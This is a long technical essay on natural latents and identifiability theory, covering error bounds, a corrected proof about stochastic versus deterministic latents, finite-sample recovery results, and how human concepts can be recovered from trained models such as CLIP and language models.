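The last section assumed that the modeller had enough pictures to know each distribution exactly, and most of the earlier theorems also need their conditions to hold exactly. In practice, sensors are noisy and datasets are finite. The natural latent theorem allows for some error by showing that any mediator determines a redund to within d + 2e bits. How useful this bound is depends on how the modeller divides the observables.

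### Grouping many observables

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and R records whether the coin favours heads. One flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about R. For two single flips, the bound is therefore 1.62 bits, which is useless because R has only 1 bit of entropy.

Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a die in terms of a weaker redundancy condition, under which any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate of the bias. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows why their error bound gets worse with more observables. Suppose that M mediates between n observables with an error of at most d, and that any n − 1 of them leave at most e bits of uncertainty about R. Then

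H(R | M) = Σ I(R; X_i | M, X_1, …, X_i−1) + H(R | M, X_1, …, X_n−1),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n − 1. By the same steps as for two observables, each term in the sum is at most d + e, and the last term is at most e. The bound is therefore (n − 1)d + ne, which equals d + 2e when n = 2.

For the coin, the flips are independent given the bias, so d is zero. Under a normal approximation, 999 flips leave about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about R, so the bound for 1,000 separate flips is 41 bits. If the modeller instead treats the flips as two groups of 500, each group leaves about 0.058 bits and the bound is 0.12 bits.

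Grouping works because two modellers can match their latents using only a few observables. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends two or three groups, and notes that requiring every observable to contain the latent's information is far stronger than necessary. Grouping also weakens the condition on Bob's latent, which has to mediate between the two halves of the run but not between the flips within each half.

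### Latents that contain noise

In the two-camera example, the light level is an exact natural latent. Suppose Alice's latent is the light level together with the result of a private coin toss. This pair still mediates between the cameras, but it is no longer a redund because neither camera shows the toss. Even so, anyone who has seen one camera's picture learns nothing more about Alice's latent from the other. Her latent is a stochastic natural latent, which means that these three quantities are zero, or at most ε in the approximate version:

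I(X1; X2 | Λ), I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2).

The first is the mediation error. The other two measure what each observable adds about Λ once the other observable is known. The definition is symmetric in the three variables, since each must make the other two independent. A researcher can therefore search a data set for such triples.

A natural latent in the original sense, which this section calls deterministic, must instead have low H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2). This requirement is stronger, because X2 cannot add more information about Λ than the uncertainty that X1 leaves. The difference matters for translation, because a stochastic latent can include the result of Alice's private coin toss, which Bob cannot work out from his own latent. Alice would therefore like to know whether the existence of a stochastic natural latent guarantees that a deterministic one about as good also exists.

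In the exact case, if a natural latent Λ exists over X1 and X2, a deterministic one exists too. The distribution of Λ is the same given x1, given x2 or given both, so it is the same for any two observations that share a value of X1 or X2. It is therefore the same throughout each block of observations connected by shared values. Once the block is known, Λ provides no further information about X1 and X2. Since X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, they must also be independent within each block, so the block label is a deterministic natural latent.

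### The failed proof of 2025

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a similar result holds for approximate latents and offered a bounty for a proof. In 2025 they closed the bounty with their own proof, in which the deterministic latent's errors are at most nine times those of the stochastic one.

The proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose that each observable adds at most ε about Λ once the other is known. Discard Λ and draw a replacement Λ′ at random from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone. X1 then adds nothing about Λ′ to what X2 provides, so one of the redundancy conditions holds exactly. The lemma claimed that the other still holds to within 9ε. Its proof had three steps:

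1. Replace the latent with a constant most of the time. This reduces all the errors in the same proportion, so it seems enough to prove the bound for arbitrarily small errors.
2. When two distributions are close, approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them by twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes.
3. Hellinger distance obeys the ordinary rules of geometry. Up to a constant, the old and new latents are three steps of length √ε apart, and (3√ε)² = 9ε.

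Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the second step fails. The approximation requires the ratio p/q to be close to 1, but the first step makes p and q smaller without changing their ratio. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2 in one distribution and 0.1 in the other, dividing both by a million makes the difference tiny, but the divergence is still about 13% larger than the approximation. If p is 1,000 times as large as q, the divergence is about three times the approximation, however small both probabilities are.

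Gillen and Harwood also found a counterexample in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. Further work produced examples in which the factor had no limit, so the lemma is false for every constant. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical tests but had taken them for rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood confirmed theirs with high-precision arithmetic.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proves a version of the step that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. The square root of this divergence is a true distance, so a proof can add up the errors from several steps. The result does not settle the original conjecture, because natural latent theory measures error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

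### The search for a constant

The conjecture could still be true even though the lemma was false. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen searched for counterexamples by computing the best stochastic and deterministic latents for many distributions and comparing the sums of their three errors. For two binary observables, the best deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic latent's. With three values per observable, the searches found ratios of up to about 1.79, although the optimiser often got stuck in these searches. They also nearly proved the conjecture for two evenly split binary observables, but showed only that their best stochastic latent was a local optimum.

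A constant and a copy of X1 are always available as deterministic latents. The constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X1; X2). The copy has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is H(X1 | X2). For many of the distributions that Harwood and Gillen tried, the better of these two was very close to the best deterministic latent, but in general it can be much worse. For example, if two strings of 2k random bits share their first k bits and are otherwise independent, the shared bits are an exact natural latent, while the constant and the copy each have an error of k bits.

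In 2026 David Lorell announced a proof that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times that of any stochastic latent. He had used large language models to help produce the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof gave C = 1,771. A researcher who had written a separate formal statement of the conjecture found that the proof also covered that version. Contributors then reduced the constant to 698 and later to 96. One of them also reported a proof that C must be at least 1.948, so the earlier numerical searches had missed worse cases.

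The size of the theorem's constant factor determines when the theorem is useful. For two binary observables, I(X1; X2) + H(X1 | X2) = H(X1), which is at most 1 bit. The two terms on the left are the total errors of a constant latent and a copy of X1, so at least one of these latents always has a total error of half a bit or less. With a factor of 96, the theorem improves on this only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.005 bits, whereas a factor of 2 would raise that threshold to a quarter of a bit. The theorem can be useful at larger errors when the observables carry more information, because the errors of a constant latent and a copy can then be much larger.

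### Why the theorem adds the errors together

The noisy copy from an earlier section is a counterexample to the version that requires the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one and then limits its redundancy error. X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of it with a 10% chance of being flipped, so they share 0.531 bits and each leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other.

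Suppose that Alice's latent equals X1 with probability λ and is blank otherwise, and that whether it is blank is independent of the observables. Its mediation error is (1 − λ) × 0.531, because a blank latent leaves the observables as dependent as they were without it. Its redundancy errors sum to λ × 0.469.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors, added (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
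| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| X1 shown 1% of the time | 0.526 | 0.005 | 0.530 |
| X1 shown half the time | 0.266 | 0.234 | 0.500 |
| X1 shown always | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

Only the first and last rows are deterministic. If Alice shows X1 1% of the time, a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than hers cannot be constant. Any non-constant deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits. This follows from arranging the four combinations of X1 and X2 in a square. A non-constant function must take different values at the ends of at least two sides, and each of those sides adds half of 0.469 bits. The deterministic latent's redundancy error is therefore at least 100 times Alice's, and this ratio grows without limit as she makes λ smaller.

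The difficulty disappears when the errors are added together, because a copy of X1 has a total error of 0.469 bits, which is no more than the total for any value of λ. Randomization allows a stochastic latent to vary continuously between a constant and a copy. A deterministic latent can't do this, so reducing one of its errors may require increasing another.

### Nearly equal distributions

Identifiability theorems assume that two models have exactly the same distribution over the observables. In practice, the distributions of two trained models are only approximately equal. A theorem that p_θ₁ = p_θ₂ implies equivalent latents does not apply in this case, and the latents can be very different.

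In the weekday and weekend example, the blind's variance is 1 on weekdays but different at weekends, and the smaller the difference, the more pictures are needed to rule out a rival model. Suppose the rival rotates the lamp and the blind by 45 degrees and treats the two resulting variables as independent on both types of day. It fits the weekday pictures as well as the true model does. If the blind's weekend variance is 4, each weekend picture provides on average 0.32 bits of evidence against the rival, so about 31 pictures provide the ten bits needed to favour the true model by roughly 1,000 to 1. If the variance is 1.02, each picture provides on average only 0.00007 bits, and the same evidence takes about 140,000 pictures. These figures are calculated from the definitions and do not come from a published source.

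The lamp and the blind are identifiable in both cases. But as the variance gets closer to 1, the rival's predictions become almost perfect while its latents remain 45 degrees away from the true ones.

Language models have the same problem. For many of them, the probability of the next word y after a text x has the form

log p(y | x) = η(x) · t(y) − A(x),

where η(x) is the vector in the network's last hidden layer, t(y) is a vector for each word, and A(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their vectors η(x) are linear functions of each other, provided that the vectors vary enough. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, describe what happens when the match is only approximate. According to their account, Nielsen and colleagues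 (2025) showed that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions does not imply similar vectors. Nielsen and colleagues also found a condition on other measures of distance under which closeness in the predictions does imply closeness in the vectors.

Rare words help explain this result. Suppose one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. The difference adds less than 0.00001 bits to the divergence, but it changes the natural logarithm of the word's probability by 6.9, and the vectors η(x) and t(y) have to account for that change.

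The earlier example of two million-bit observables showed that natural latents are also sensitive to small differences in predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests a latent that changes less. For each observable, the modeller draws a new value from its distribution given the other observables, and uses the set of new values as the latent. Alice's latent then nearly always contains the million shared bits, and Bob's nearly always contains noise, but each has a tiny chance of containing what the other usually contains. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the observables, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits, on average, about what a given value of the latent implies. The post also proves a general bound for this construction, but calls it mediocre because it grows with the number of observables.

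*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* studies latents that remain natural when the proportions of a mixture change. Such a latent is also natural over each component, so two people who disagree only about the proportions could both use it.

### How many samples recovery takes

The calculation with the blind's variance gives the number of pictures needed to reject one particular rival. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, tries to determine how many samples a learner needs to recover all the latents with the help of an auxiliary variable U. The answer it gives is

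N = constant × (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

Here n is the number of latents and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The recovery error ε is one minus the mean correlation between learned and true latents, and Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latents' distributions under two different values of U. Halving the error should therefore take four times as many samples, and doubling the number of latents should take about twice as many.

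The proof first shows that, with N samples, the trained encoder's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a multiple of (n + log(1/δ))/N. It then shows that the recovery error is at most a multiple of the square root of this excess divided by Δ. Lyu and Fu published the first finite-sample result for this method in 2022, with a slower rate.

A positive Δ does not guarantee that the latents can be recovered. This objection is an inference from the earlier theory, not a published result. If U changes only the means of Gaussian latents, Δ is positive, but a rotation of the latents fits the data equally well for every value of U. No number of samples can then recover the latents, even though the formula gives a finite sample size. The proof assumes that the loss rises steeply in every direction around its minimum and attributes this to a positive Δ, but in this example the loss stays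 the same along the rotation.

Jiang also claims that no method can do better, except in the constant. The proof sketch uses a family of problems that have the same mixing function and differ only in the latents' means. A single encoder that inverts that function would solve all of them, so the need to tell the problems apart does not seem to limit how well a learner can recover the latents.

Simulations matched the predicted effects of n and Δ almost perfectly, but not the effect of the sample size N. In theory, the error should shrink in proportion to N^(−0.5). Jiang tried 15 configurations, and the first to show any decrease had an exponent of −0.0014. At that rate, a thousand times as much data would reduce the error by about 1%, instead of by the predicted factor of 32. Jiang attributes the gap to the limits of neural network training, since the theorem's main version assumes that the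 learner finds the encoder with the lowest loss on the sample. If that is right, more data would help little until training methods improve.

### Mixing functions that nearly preserve distances

A modeller can get a guarantee that holds approximately by restricting how much the mixing function or the network distorts distances. Nelson and colleagues study networks in which an encoder turns the data into a few coordinates and a decoder turns these into an output. Suppose that two trained networks give the same outputs, and that their decoders stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. A rotation, reflection or shift then turns one set of coordinates into the other, with an error of at most

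c √(2L + L²) Δ′,

where c and Δ′ do not depend on the network or on L.

The map from one network's coordinates to the other's applies the first decoder and then inverts the second. If both decoders nearly preserve distances, so does this map, and a map of Euclidean space that preserves distances exactly can only rotate, reflect or shift it. This rules out strongly curved alternative coordinates, such as total brightness and the window's share of it.

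Because of the square root, the factor shrinks slowly as the distortion falls. A distortion of 1% gives a factor of 0.14, and a factor of 0.01 requires a distortion of only about 0.005%. According to Nelson and colleagues, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) make weaker assumptions about the mixing function but bound only the average error, not the largest.

A rotation can still mix the latents. If they are independent and non-Gaussian, linear independent component analysis can find the rotation that separates them, and Nelson and colleagues prove that a small error before this step leads to only a small error after it.

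Some pictures roughly preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square on a black background, where moving the square slightly to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever it starts. Equal movements therefore produce equal changes in the picture. If the square's size also varies, this no longer holds, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. The distortion is then limited only if the sizes and positions stay within a suitable range.

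### Agreement between training runs and recovery of the truth

Nelson and colleagues call the guarantee for two networks "statistical identifiability", meaning that separate training runs give the same representation up to simple changes. They use "structural identifiability" for recovering the latents that produced the data, which this guarantee does not cover. If every run comes within a small error of the true latents, the runs must also be close to one another, but two runs can agree without recovering those latents. For example, two networks trained on the light meters might both learn total brightness and the window's share of it instead.

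To extend their result from agreement to recovery of the true latents, Nelson and colleagues also assume that these latents are independent and non-Gaussian, that the true mixing function nearly preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs the data perfectly.

The first test of agreement used pairs of small autoencoders trained on MNIST from different random starting points. Making the networks more or less nonlinear controlled how much the decoders could distort distances. Pairs with less distortion agreed more closely, as the theorem predicts.

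They then compared networks that other researchers had trained twice with the same design and data. The table gives the average distance between the two representations, as a fraction of the representation's diameter, after different kinds of alignment. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and ResNet-18 classifies images.

| Pair of networks | Reordering coordinates | Independent component analysis | Best rotation | Best linear map |
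|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The researchers found the best rotation and linear map by comparing the two networks' responses to the same inputs. Independent component analysis, which did not use this matching, achieved 25% of the best rotation's improvement for the Pythia pair, 40% for the ResNet pair and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. Even the best linear map left an average error of 13% of the diameter for the Pythia pair. The networks therefore agree substantially, but much less closely than the theorem for identical predictions would imply.

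Nelson and colleagues tested recovery on four sets of images with known factors. They trained an ordinary autoencoder on each set and applied linear independent component analysis to its coordinates. The analysis raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65 on a measure of how far each coordinate depends on a single factor, where 1 is perfect. The best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. On the only set with photographs of a real object, a robot arm, the score was 0.44, and one of the specialised methods reached 0.51. These are best-case results, because the researchers followed an earlier protocol that uses the true factors to choose each method's settings. Locatello and colleagues found that there is no reliable way to make that choice without labels.

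The largest test used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene has changed the cells, but differences between laboratory plates also affect the images. Nelson and colleagues trained decision trees on the network's coordinates to tell altered cells from unaltered ones, and tested them on plates not used in training. For the gene MTOR, the probability that a tree-based classifier ranked an altered sample above an unaltered one was 0.663 with the original coordinates. It rose to 0.690 after the researchers made the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, and to 0.705 after independent component analysis. A random rotation instead gave 0.679.

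Independent component analysis also did better than the random rotation for the other five genes. The two versions contain the same information, but a decision tree splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so it benefits when a useful factor has its own coordinate. The choice of axes mattered here for a real scientific task. But the true biological factors in these cells are unknown, so we can't tell from this test whether the new axes correspond to them.

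## Which of these conditions human concepts meet

Human concepts are easier to check for in a model than the unknown biological factors behind OpenPhenom's images, since people can say whether an animal is a dog or a room is bright. A theorem guarantees that a model contains such a concept only if the concept meets the theorem's conditions.

### A concept inside a more detailed model

Suppose that half the animals in a shelter are dogs and half are cats. Alice's model includes only whether an animal is a dog or a cat. Bob's also includes its breed, size, age and throat shape. Both models make the same predictions about how an animal looks (X1) and sounds (X2), and Bob's latents mediate between X1 and X2.

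If the look and the sound are each enough to tell whether the animal is a dog, Alice's variable is a redund, so Bob's latents (breed, size and so on) determine its value, "dog" or "cat". Alice's variable need not determine Bob's latents, because knowing that an animal is a dog does not reveal its breed.

Redundancy ensures that Bob's model contains Alice's concept. If her variable also mediates between look and sound, it is a natural latent. It then captures everything the two observables share, so it determines every variable in Bob's model that can be inferred from the look alone and also from the sound alone.

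*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to a neural network trained to predict the rolls of a biased die. Alice predicts the rolls from the die's bias, while the network's internal workings are messy. If a researcher finds that the first 100 rolls are independent of the next 100 given some of the network's internal activations, those activations must approximately encode the bias, perhaps along with much else. If the researcher finds activations that can be nearly determined from either set of 100 rolls alone, such as the rate at which the die shows a 1 or a 2, the bias must approximately determine those activations. Only activations that meet both conditions are equivalent to the bias.

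### Two senses and a yes-or-no concept

Real senses make mistakes, so suppose that sight and hearing are equally accurate at telling dogs from cats, and that each is as accurate for dogs as for cats. The redundancy error e is the uncertainty that one sense leaves about the animal. Any exact mediator M in Bob's model leaves at most 2e bits of uncertainty about the animal, compared with the concept's entropy of 1 bit.

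| Accuracy of each sense | Redundancy error e (bits) | Bound for any mediator, 2e (bits) | Accuracy of a guess from M, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.94 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.57 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 97% |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.02 | 99.7% |

The bound is weak at 95% accuracy, because Bob's latents could leave more than half of the concept's single bit undetermined, but at 99.9% they leave almost none of it undetermined.

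The last column comes from counting errors, which gives a more useful guarantee for a yes-or-no concept. This argument follows from the definitions and is not a published result. If each sense is wrong 5% of the time, their verdicts agree at least 90% of the time. Because the verdicts are independent given M, the probability that they agree given M is a weighted average of the probabilities that the visual verdict is "dog" and that it is "cat", so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Someone who knows M and guesses the likelier visual verdict therefore matches the actual one at least 90% of the time. Since the visual verdict is wrong 5% of the time, the guess is right about the animal at least 85% of the time.

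These figures are worst cases. If the two senses' errors are independent and Bob draws his verdict at random given what both senses indicate, as in the lamp-sensor example, his verdict matches Alice's 95% of the time. Knowing his verdict then leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about hers.

Looking at an animal more than once, like repeating a sensor reading, helps only if the errors are independent. They may not be if the animal is a cat that looks like a small dog.

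### Features that stay correlated

Mediation is harder to satisfy because traits are correlated even among members of the same category. Large dogs usually have deep barks, so someone who already knows that an animal is a dog can still learn about its bark by seeing how large it is.

Suppose that look and sound each reveal the species exactly, half the dogs are large, and the pitch of a dog's bark matches its size 90% of the time. A dog's look then provides 0.53 bits of information about its sound. If half the animals are cats, and cats have no such pattern, the mediation error of "dog or cat" is 0.27 bits. Adding the dog's size to the latent removes this error but creates a redundancy error of 0.23 bits, the same trade-off as for the chair and the lamp in paired pictures.

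Bob's model still determines whether the animal is a dog, because that requires only redundancy. But it also determines whether the animal is a cat or a dog of any size, which carries no information, and it nearly determines whether the animal is a large dog. Without mediation, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the division into dogs and cats over a coarser or finer one.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that words such as "car", "tree" and "rolling" probably require more complicated structures, each with several latents and conditions. One proposal uses two sets of latents, each natural over different variables once the other set is known. For example, what dogs are generally like might be natural over two large groups of animals, given which of the animals are dogs. Whether a particular animal is a dog might be natural over its own features, given what dogs are generally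 like. Size and bark would still be correlated among dogs, so this version may need further latents for breeds.

### Recovering a chosen concept from selected data

Labels and descriptions offer another route to human concepts, and can serve as auxiliary variables or additional views in identifiability theory. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) use them to recover only chosen concepts, leaving the other latents unidentified.

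Their model for a picture is X = f(Z), where f is differentiable and invertible. The latents may have any distribution, and they need not be what really produced the pictures. A concept is a direction a in the space of latents, and its value in a picture is

y = a · z.

In the light-meter example, total brightness, y = z1 + z2, is a concept of this kind. A person who calls a room bright may mean this total, even though it was an obstacle for a modeller who wanted to separate the lamp from the window.

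The data include an unselected set of pictures and several selected sets. To make a selected set, someone keeps pictures that appear to have the concept at some level b. Rajendran and colleagues assume that the person's judgement has Gaussian noise with variance σ², so the log ratio of the selected density to the unselected one is

−(y − b)²/(2σ²) + constant.

The mixing function cancels, as it does when one compares two values of an auxiliary variable. One selected set therefore reveals how far each picture is from level b, but not in which direction. If the person makes a second set at level b′, the difference between the two log ratios is

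(b − b′)y/σ² + constant.

This gives y up to scale and shift. One concept therefore takes three data sets, including the unselected one.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 data sets are typically enough to determine the values of n concepts up to order, scale and shift, even when each set selects on several concepts at once and the modeller does not know which. The concepts must be linearly independent. Some combination of the log ratios must cancel all the squared terms while leaving a linear term for every concept, and the sets must be varied enough to isolate each squared term. For any two concepts, there must also be a set that selects on the first but not the second. If someone only collects objects that are both red and large, no method can tell which property guided the choice.

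The number of data sets needed depends on how many concepts the person wants, not on how many latents there are. With 1,000 latents and five chosen concepts, seven data sets are enough, whereas recovering every latent by intervention would take at least 1,000. Adapting the earlier proof of Khemakhem and colleagues to this problem would take 2n + 1 data sets for n concepts, or eleven in this example.

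The linearity assumption is less restrictive than it appears, though this is an inference from the set-up and not a published result. Since f is arbitrary and Z need not be the true latents, a modeller can often choose coordinates in which a curved concept becomes linear. The noise assumption is more restrictive, because it requires the person's judgements to be equally precise at every level of the concept, as measured in those coordinates.

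As with other auxiliary variables, selection recovers a concept that fails the redundancy condition, because the person's noisy judgement does not determine y.

### Tests on synthetic data, pictures and text

Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with two to four concepts and three to eight latents. They trained a network to distinguish each selected set from the unselected one, using a last layer with the form of the log ratio. The learned values accounted for 94% to 99% of the variation in the true values and had a mean correlation with them of 0.86 to 0.98.

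They also examined two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, using pictures of simple rendered shapes. A caption such as "a red flower" selects pictures by two concepts at once, so CLIP's training data resemble those in the theorem. The researchers used known labels to find a direction for each factor. On new pictures, the values along these directions clustered around a different level for each shape, and the two models' values were approximately linear functions of each other, as the theorem predicts. This supports the linear view of concepts, but the researchers caution that it does not explain CLIP, because CLIP's training objective does not match their assumptions.

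In a third experiment, they modified a method that makes a language model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Replacing the vector with a matrix improved LLaMA's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark. This is evidence that the geometric idea is useful, but it doesn't test recovery, because nobody knows the true value of a concept like truthfulness inside the model.

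### Alignment with a particular person

A concept recovered in this way is relative to the person who selected the data. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) argues that a representation is interpretable only relative to someone who has to understand it. For example, a doctor may need an explanation to include the concept "intraepithelial", but a patient would find that explanation meaningless.

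Marconato and colleagues therefore define alignment between a machine's variables and a particular person's concepts. Alignment is stronger than disentanglement, in which each learned coordinate depends on at most one true factor. In the shelter, one coordinate might match an animal's weight and another the length of its snout. The representation would be disentangled, but the concepts of a visitor who thinks only in terms of dogs and cats would still depend on both coordinates. They also consider concepts that form blocks and concepts that influence one another, and they connect the latter case with causal abstraction.

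Labels do not guarantee alignment. Suppose a network gives large dogs a 97% probability of being dogs and small dogs 93%. Every label is correct, but a later part of the system could use the "dog" variable to infer the dog's size. Researchers call this concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues show that it is a failure of disentanglement and note that checking the labels alone is not enough to detect it.

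Matching variables to concepts is easy if identification has already succeeded. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) assumes in its main setting that the learned variables and the person's concepts both correspond to the true causal variables, though their order may differ and each may be transformed. The remaining task is to match each concept to a learned variable and fit one regression per pair. An extension allows a concept to depend on a group of causal variables. But a concept such as "dog" may not correspond to any causal variable or convenient group of them, and the regressions cannot establish that it does.

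### Learning concepts by comparing classes

In the shelter, "dog" is the concept to be recovered, but *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) treats such categories as known labels and recovers the concepts that distinguish them. For example, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but sharks are predators with sleek bodies and turtles have shells. Comparing the two classes separates the shell from the shark's concepts, and separates "predator" and "sleek body", as a pair, from the shell and the ocean. Separating "predator" from "sleek body" requires another class, such as a predator without a sleek body.

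Their condition for separating every class-dependent concept is called structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has it, and every other class-dependent concept must occur in at least one of the remaining classes. Suppose there are three concepts and four classes:

| Concept | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
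| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Classes 1 and 3 separate concept A, because class 1 has A, while class 3 has B and C but not A. Similarly, classes 1 and 2 separate B, and classes 1 and 4 separate C. With further technical conditions, including a preference for few links between classes and concepts, this identifies each concept up to reordering and an invertible function, without needing the 2n + 1 classes that the general auxiliary-variable theorem requires. But if every dog breed has both "furry" and "barks", comparing breeds cannot separate these two concepts.

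The theorem also assumes that concepts are independent given the class. In the paper's example, "wings" and "feathers" are related in general but independent once the animal is known to be a bird. This can fail because penguins have flippers for wings and short, dense feathers, so the two features remain related among birds. The dog's size and bark raise the same difficulty for natural latents, since a natural latent must mediate between features much as the class label must mediate between concepts here.

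In synthetic tests, the recovered concepts matched the true ones more closely when the data met the structural conditions. On clothing pictures, the researchers changed one of the method's coordinates at a time and interpreted the results as changes in a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic tests provide, because the true concepts are known only in the synthetic data.

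### Concepts in language models

A language model learns from text without anyone selecting examples of a concept, but Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) connect its internal vectors to concepts in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that the preceding text x and the next word y are independent given a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic, tense and sentiment. The set is therefore a mediator, and the concepts in it may depend on each other in any way.

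By Bayes' rule, mediation implies that for any c

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

After averaging both sides over c with weights p(c | y), the first term on the right no longer depends on x, and the second is a weighted sum of the log probabilities, given x, of the different combinations of concepts. As in the previous section, the left side is η(x) · t(y) − A(x), where η(x) is the vector in the model's last hidden layer. Subtracting the equation for one word from the equations for others removes A(x). If the words' vectors t(y) are varied enough, one can then solve for η(x), which is approximately a linear function of the values log p(c | x).

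The approximation requires the last term of the equation to be small. Liu and colleagues assume that the text and the next word together almost determine the concepts, and that the distribution of concepts changes only slightly from one next word to another. The second assumption is nearly the opposite of redundancy, because a next word that revealed the concepts would change their distribution a lot. The concepts in this theorem are therefore not natural latents over the text and the next word. They might be natural latents over larger parts of a text. For example, either half of a long document usually reveals its language and topic. This comparison follows from the definitions and is not a published result.

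To test the theory on real models, the researchers used 27 yes-or-no concepts, each with pairs of words that differ only in that concept, as "man" and "woman" differ in gender. For each concept, they computed the direction in which the model's vectors changed between the two words in a pair, and trained a linear classifier. In the LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, each classifier lined up with the direction for its own concept much more than with the others, as predicted. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the classifiers and directions came from the same pairs.

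The 2025 theorem concerns combinations of concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the text alone almost determines every concept, η(x) is approximately a linear mixture of the log probabilities of single concepts. The paper's method is designed to undo this mixing. Many decompositions give the same vectors, especially when there are more concepts than coordinates, so the method also assumes that only a few concepts are active in any text. It compared favourably with sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for finding concepts in a network's activations. Without the sparsity assumption, the theory leaves the concepts mixed, much as auxiliary variables leave Gaussian latents mixed when only the latents' means change.

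### How few examples a word needs

The theorems above are about recovering concepts from very large amounts of data, but children can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a child must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before hearing the word.

If there are 20 kinds of object, a word could cover any of 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of them. If an adult tells a child whether the word applies to each of three objects, the answers can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 possibilities. To learn the word from these answers, the child must already have ruled out almost all of the million combinations, or at least considered them very unlikely.

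Natural latents could provide a short list of candidates, because any two natural latents over the same parts of the world are equivalent. Speakers who make the same predictions would then have the same list. But the argument does not show that the list comes from the world. Children might share it because human brains are alike, or because adults show what they mean by how they point, look and talk. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik, Leon and Lawrence therefore treat similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

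Machines that have learned human concepts provide a partial reply. Erik and colleagues mention networks that learned to represent trees while generating images, and AlphaZero, which learned human chess concepts by playing against itself. AlphaZero is stronger evidence because it had no human games to copy, but chess is a game that people designed, with a small set of exact rules.

### Disputes about natural abstractions

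Erik and colleagues separate the wider claim, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis, into two parts. The universality hypothesis is that many systems that learn about the world arrive at similar abstractions, or high-level summaries. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions consist of information that many parts of the world contain or that persists over time. The second hypothesis could describe some abstractions well even if the first were false.

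Evidence on universality is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell point to human-interpretable structure in neural networks and to the success of merging separately trained ones. Erik and colleagues add that image networks often develop similar circuits, but they cite a 2014 study that found features unique to single networks. In a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, networks learned a mathematical operation in different ways even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. The biological evidence is mixed too. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, but only some animals arrange such neurons in pinwheel patterns.

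Some of these differences are not evidence against natural latents. In the mathematical task, the inputs and the correct answer share only that answer, so it is the natural latent between them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect two networks to calculate the answer in the same way. This argument follows from the definitions, but it means that natural latents explain less about how networks work than a general claim of universality would.

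Another worry is that abstractions may form a continuous range. Erik and colleagues give the example of a gear. One system might track its rotation speed and temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two, with any weights. Mediation rules out the weighted sum if two parts of the gear share both quantities, because the sum leaves out some of what the parts share. Separating speed from temperature would still require parts that share only one of them, as with overlapping views. Charlie Steiner has raised the related concern that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful. Uniqueness over one pair of parts does not resolve this concern, since there are many ways to choose the parts.

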